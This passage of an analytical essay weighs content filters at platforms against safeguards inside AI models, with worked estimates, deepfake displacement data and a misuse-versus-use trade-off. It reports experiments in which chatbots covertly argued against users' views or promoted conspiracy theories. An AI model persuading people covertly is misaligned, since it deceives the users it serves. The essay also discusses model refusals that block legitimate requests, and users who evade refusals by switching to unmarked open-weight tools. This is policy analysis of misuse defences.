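Better detection would not be enough to carry out those recommendations if nobody acts on what the software finds. In an earlier case, about 100,000 people saw a manipulated video of a protest concerning former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Meta's software had correctly flagged the video, shown it to fewer people outside the United States and queued it for fact-checkers, but they never reached it because there were too many other posts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving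 manipulated content on Facebook*.

### Do AI labels change what people believe?

Labels seem to make people more sceptical of both true and false material. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi reported that labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered how accurate people thought it was and how willing they were to share it, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

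Labelling some posts may also change how people judge the unlabelled ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people considered the false headlines without one more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings. Those warnings were about truth rather than AI, but viewers could easily draw a similar conclusion from a missing AI label.

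Whether labels reduce deception overall would then depend on how many fakes a platform labels. Suppose a platform labels a share *L* of equally popular fakes, and each label reduces belief in that fake by *b*. Each unlabelled fake gains *c* in belief because it looks authentic by comparison. Labelling reduces belief in fakes overall only if:

*Lb* > (1 − *L*)*c*

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that a third of deepfakes on public risks were labelled. At that rate, labelling helps only if *c* is less than half of *b*. If 80% of fakes were labelled, it would help as long as *c* was less than four times *b*.

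People may also accept an argument while knowing that it came from AI. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The effect was much smaller only when the AI had to argue without evidence. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation gave people some protection. The first experiment used true information to correct false beliefs, so its participants may have had less reason to resist.

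Labelling a political message as AI-generated could make it more effective. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from AI rather than a person. That might reduce hostility between political camps, but it would also help propagandists willing to disclose that they used AI. A label on a fake video of a councillor tells viewers that it is not a real recording, but a label on a written argument does not show whether the argument is honest.

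### Persuasion that never reaches a feed

A chatbot can try to change someone's mind in a private conversation that doesn't pass through any social platform. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

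Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that ordinary experiments probably overstate the danger, because they assign people to a persuasive conversation most users would never choose to have. A 1-point change could still matter in a close vote if it applied to everyone who used a popular chatbot, since 1% of ten million users is 100,000 people. But the study measured views on one policy, which may be easier to change than a vote.

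When people do have such conversations, AI is very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in nearly 19,000 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, and raised almost three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers did. Its main advantage was how much information it could supply quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments that AI was also more persuasive than standard campaign adverts.

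Chatbots' ability to persuade people has not yet produced clear effects outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if it worked as well in ordinary life, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results. Part of the difficulty may be getting people to listen, which the covert networks on Facebook also mostly failed to do. But covert persuasion by a chatbot would be hard to see from outside, so a lack of public evidence is less reassuring for chatbots than for adverts.

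One set of experiments suggests that platforms often could not detect a chatbot's influence from what users post afterwards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Arguing for a theory substantially increased belief in it, but had little effect on the practice social media posts that participants wrote afterwards.

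## How much does filtering add to the safeguards in the models?

Multiplying four shares gives a rough estimate of the harm that a filter at a distribution chokepoint prevents:

share of harm prevented = share that passes a gatekeeper × share caught × share of exposure still to come × share not displaced

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the harm from some kind of fake would come through large platforms, which catch 85% of it. They act when 20% of the views are still to come, and 80% of what they remove does not turn up elsewhere. The platforms then prevent 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 11% of the harm. Catching every fake would raise that only to 13%. If the platforms ran the same filter at upload, before anyone had seen the fakes, they would prevent 54%.

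Now suppose that model-level safeguards stop half of all attempts, so the platforms receive only the other half.

| Platforms' filter | Prevents, of the harm that reaches it | Safeguards and filter together | Added by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts late | 11% | 55% | 5 points |
| Acts at upload | 54% | 77% | 27 points |
| Acts at upload, but catches only 40% | 26% | 63% | 13 points |

The formula is a simplification because the shares can affect one another. For example, a stricter filter catches more but may also drive more people to another service.

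### When both layers miss the same people

The 77% is probably too high, because it assumes that the filter works as well against people who got past the model's safeguards as it would against everyone. Someone whose request a model refuses may switch to an open-weight model that adds no provenance signals, which makes the result harder for a platform to recognise. If this lowers the share caught from 85% to 40%, the two layers together prevent 63%.

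The safeguards and the filter can fail on the same harm even if nobody changes tools. Suppose careless people cause 60% of the harm and determined people cause the other 40%. The safeguards prevent 80% of the harm from careless people and 5% of the harm from determined people. The filter prevents 80% of the harm from careless people that reaches it and 15% of the harm from determined people. Used alone, the safeguards would prevent 50% of all harm and the filter 54%, as before. Together they prevent 65%, rather than the 77% they would prevent if their failures were independent. Determined people cause nearly all the harm that remains.

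If the safeguards would prevent 50% of the harm on their own and the filter would prevent 54%, together they could in principle prevent anything from 54% to 100%. The total would be 54% if the filter caught everything the safeguards would have stopped anyway, and 100% if it caught everything they missed. So we can't work out how much the filter adds from those two percentages alone.

The same problem arises in making AI systems themselves safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster happens only if all ten fail at once. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the protections always fail together.

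Real failures tend to coincide. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. People with similar training made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. A later study found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

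A developer and a platform that both ask a language model to judge the same picture may therefore be running much the same check twice. A weaker filter that uses different information can prevent more additional harm. In the invented example, the upload filter adds 13 points once people have moved to unmarked tools. A filter based on accounts and payments that prevented only 40% of the harm, whichever tool people used, would add 20.

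### How one layer can help the other

A developer can also make misuse easier for others to stop. Anderljung and Hazell consider this one of the best reasons to intervene in a model, because it has so little effect on legitimate users. The developer could, for example, watermark the model's output. It could also keep a database of everything the model has written, so that others could check suspicious text against it, though Anderljung and Hazell warn that this would be expensive, sometimes wrong and bad for privacy. They also suggest a classifier that recognises a particular model's output, even an open-weight model's. The classifier's owner would keep it on a private server so that abusers could not easily study how to evade it.

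Information about accounts may be more useful than any of these. For example, OpenAI's information led Meta to the covert network with the fake think tank. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, lists sharing information with outside defenders among its members' safety measures. Its members test their safeguards together as well as individually, since some problems may appear only when they work together. To test a developer's safeguards together with a platform's filter, the two companies would have to share examples of what each had missed.

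Refusals can make a platform's filter less effective. Suppose a popular image generator marks all its images and refuses no requests, and the platforms' upload filter prevents 54% of the harm. The developer then introduces refusals, which deter some of the people who want to cause harm. The rest move to an unmarked tool, against which the filter prevents only 26%. The total share of harm prevented rises to 63% if the refusals deter half of these people, but falls to 40% if they deter only a fifth. In this example, the refusals have to stop more than about 39% of attempts to reduce harm overall.

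That is close to the worst case, because many people would reword their request and stay with the tool that marks its output. The effect also matters only where being AI-generated is good evidence that content is harmful, which might be true of a realistic video of a politician but not of an advert.

### Rough values for five kinds of misuse

Researchers have measured almost none of the four shares for specific kinds of AI misuse. Most of the values below are guesses, meant to show which share limits the result. "By design" means the filter acts before anyone receives the material.

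| Misuse | Passes a gatekeeper | Caught | Exposure still to come | Not displaced | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | 0.7 (guess) | 0.9 (guess) | 1 (by design) | 0.7 (guess) | 44% |
| New sexual images of adults | 0.5 (guess) | 0.5 (guess) | 0.2 (measured on news posts) | 0.6 (guess) | 3% |
| Scam adverts | 1 (by definition) | 0.5 (guess) | 0.8 (guess) | 0.5 (guess) | 20% |
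| Phishing email | 1 (by definition) | 0.9 (guess) | 1 (by design) | 0.8 (guess) | 72% |
| Covert influence on social media | 0.8 (guess) | 0.5 (guess) | 0.5 (guess) | 0.6 (guess) | 12% |

The only measured value comes from Facebook news posts that were removed after a median of 21 hours. It may be too high for sexual images, which TikTok took an average of six days to act on in 2024. But it may understate the benefit to a victim who fears that an employer will find the image years later. If platforms could block these images at upload, the 3% would rise to 15%.

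For scam adverts, the estimate of harm prevented means little because the share caught is so uncertain. Meta's published figures are compatible with filtering catching 14% of these adverts or 94%. With the other guesses unchanged, filtering would prevent anywhere from 6% to 38% of the harm.

The phishing estimate has better support, though it is indirect. Anderljung and Hazell cite research by Microsoft and Google staff estimating that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. That implies the companies were stopping about 99.7%. That research predates today's AI models and covers ordinary spam, most of which is easier to recognise than a carefully written phishing message, so 90% seems a safer guess.

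Nobody knows how many covert influence networks go undetected. Some of the networks Meta found already had tens of thousands of followers, so some people had been exposed to them before Meta found them.

How much filtering adds also depends on how much the model's safeguards stop on their own. The figures below for safeguards are guesses too, and the combined figures are probably too high because they assume that safeguards and filters fail independently.

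| Misuse | Safeguards alone | Safeguards and filter | Added by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | 0% | 44% | 44 points |
| New sexual images of adults | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Scam adverts | 20% | 36% | 16 points |
| Phishing email | 10% | 75% | 65 points |
| Covert influence on social media | 10% | 21% | 11 points |

Safeguards in a model can't stop someone from reposting an existing file. They also do little against phishing, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave. A developer can have its model refuse to make nudes, which probably deters many casual users, but an estimate of 50% may be too high.

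*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfake images, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Most were on the model-sharing site Civitai. Their targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers, and 96% of the roughly 2,000 models examined closely targeted women. If safeguards in the models stop only 20% of attempts, safeguards and filtering together prevent about 22%.

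### Where the deepfake makers went

The guess that 60% of blocked sexual images do not reappear elsewhere may also be too high. After Reddit banned its deepfake forum, which had over 90,000 subscribers, many members moved to MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act.

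In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for the effect of those two events on three other sites. For each site, they built a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend as the deepfake section before the events, then compared the two over the next 23 weeks. They name only 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the others.

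| Site and section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of these requests seemed to be about private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. Two other categories on Website B, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", did not change significantly.

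Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of falling. Their results are good evidence that the closure and the coming law did not suppress deepfakes on these sites, but weaker evidence of where the extra posts came from. An earlier count found 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes, or roughly 130 a week over its seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times that weekly number. Unless MrDeepFakes had become far busier by the end, its former members cannot explain most of the increase. Better AI tools may have attracted newcomers, which the comparison with other kinds of pornography would not account for. The increase on Website A also began in March, before either event.

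Some deepfake models also moved after Civitai banned them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) relays a report that about 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, another site for sharing models. That is about one in seven of the 35,000 counted earlier, if the two counts are comparable. The rest may be harder to find, although people who had already downloaded them could keep using them.

Pushing content off a mainstream platform could still be worthwhile, even if it moves elsewhere. Rescorla compares this with the app stores' bans on pornographic apps, after which people could still watch pornography on the web. He expects strict rules on the main AI and social platforms to make sexual deepfakes considerably harder to produce and share, even though specialised sites would remain. A schoolgirl's classmates are much less likely to come across a deepfake of her on one of those sites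 than in their own feeds.

### Harms that pass no content gatekeeper

Someone who uses AI to find a flaw in a hospital's software, or to get help with a dangerous pathogen, does not need to publish anything. Almost none of the resulting harm passes through a content gatekeeper, so even the best filter would prevent almost none of it. An email provider may still catch a phishing message that begins an intrusion, but it plays no part in an attack that directly exploits a flaw in a server.

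Other defences remain outside the model, and the main one against intrusion is to repair software before attackers can exploit it. Rescorla reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Mythos model. But Mozilla had early access, and in many other cases he expects attackers with similar tools to find the flaws before anyone can distribute repairs. AI may also make it affordable to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common types of flaw, but engineers would then have to trust a lot of new code that they cannot easily review. He would start with critical systems such as hospitals and power, and with widely used open-source software that no large company maintains.

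The defences outside the model against biological and chemical weapons are physical. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, and companies that make DNA or chemicals to order can check both the order and the customer. These suppliers are chokepoints, although they inspect orders instead of content. They have a large advantage over social platforms because they can check every order before sending anything. Like hash matching, though, checking orders against a list of known dangers does not catch new ones.

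### The case for defences outside the model

*AI safety is not a model property* argues that models lack the context to recognise misuse, and this argument extends to biology. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that refused them all would have to stop helping biologists. The hardest steps, such as obtaining materials and growing cultures safely, are physical, so other people may notice them.

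Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh such choices, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In simplified form, it compares the harm that a measure prevents with the legitimate value that it destroys:

(harm from all misuse ÷ value of all legitimate use) × (share of misuse stopped ÷ share of legitimate use blocked)

A result above 1 means the measure does more good than harm. Suppose one in 1,000 emails that people write with AI is phishing, and each phishing email does 100 times as much harm as an honest email does good. The total harm from misuse is then a tenth of the total good from legitimate use. All the figures in this table are invented.

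| Measure | Harm ÷ value | Misuse stopped | Legitimate use blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses suspicious emails | 0.1 | 50% | 25% | 0.2 |
| Email provider filters them | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 |
| Model refuses risky biology questions | 10 | 50% | 25% | 20 |

The email provider does far better because it has more information than the model. Its filter also works whichever model the fraudster used, if any, which matters more as open-weight models improve. Rescorla estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by about six months to a year. A refusal by a closed model therefore delays many kinds of misuse but does not prevent them.

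Good outside defences do not exist for everything, which weakens this position. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited their own earlier finding that open models added little risk in cybersecurity because defences already existed. The discoveries in Firefox make that judgement look out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that defences outside the model are very costly and that the rest of society has to build and pay for them.

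### The case for safeguards in the model

The biology row in the table is the best argument for the opposite view. Refusals for biology are as clumsy as those for email, but the result is 20 instead of 0.2 because a single success could kill a great many people. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting a model is justified when later defences are weak, the harm is severe and the restriction can be narrow. They compare this to the way governments try to keep others from acquiring nuclear weapons because missiles are so hard to stop.

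Developers can make models refuse fewer legitimate requests. The Frontier Model Forum describes identity checks and different levels of access, which could let a verified vaccine researcher ask questions that an anonymous user cannot. If this cut the share of legitimate use that is blocked from 25% to 5%, the result in the example would rise from 20 to 100.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). On 30 November 2026 he disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and replies. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models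 require (quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The pause supports both sides. Anthropic gave up revenue because it did not expect others' defences to make up for weak filters of its own. But Anthropic is one of the leading developers, and it admitted that its filters were not good enough for its next models. The pause does not affect other developers or the open-weight models already in circulation.

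Even a temporary advantage is valuable if somebody uses the time. Six months of refusals by the newest models do little to stop fake celebrity adverts, because older models already make convincing ones. They could do a lot to prevent attacks on software, because companies could fix flaws before an equally capable open-weight model appears. Governments could also use the delay to improve the checks on DNA suppliers.

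### The case that filtering costs too much liberty

Civil-liberties critics, who object to private censorship and the scanning of messages, can also argue that a filter's benefit is only what it adds to other protections. A platform might advertise that its filter prevents 54% of some harm when the filter prevents only 13 percentage points beyond what other protections already prevent.

Good safeguards in the models also make a filter's mistakes harder to justify. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, 1,000 of them harmful, and its filter has 85% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 850 harmful posts and wrongly flags 9,990 others, or about 12 for each one it catches. If safeguards in the models halve the number of harmful posts and the remaining abusers use tools that don't mark their output, recall might fall to 40%. With the same software and rules, the filter would then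 catch 200 harmful posts and wrongly flag 9,995 others, or about 50 for each one it catches.

This argument is much stronger against some filters than others. Few people regard a spam filter as censorship, partly because it serves the person receiving the message, who can still open the spam folder. Anderljung and Hazell point out that email would be far less useful without spam filters. An advertiser whose advert is delayed for an identity check loses less than someone whose political post disappears.

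Moving the safeguards into the model would not remove the conflict. A chatbot's refusal can keep someone from getting lawful information, and the developer does not have to give a reason. Developers also monitor requests to find patterns of misuse, and those requests may include medical worries or political opinions that the user would never post in public.
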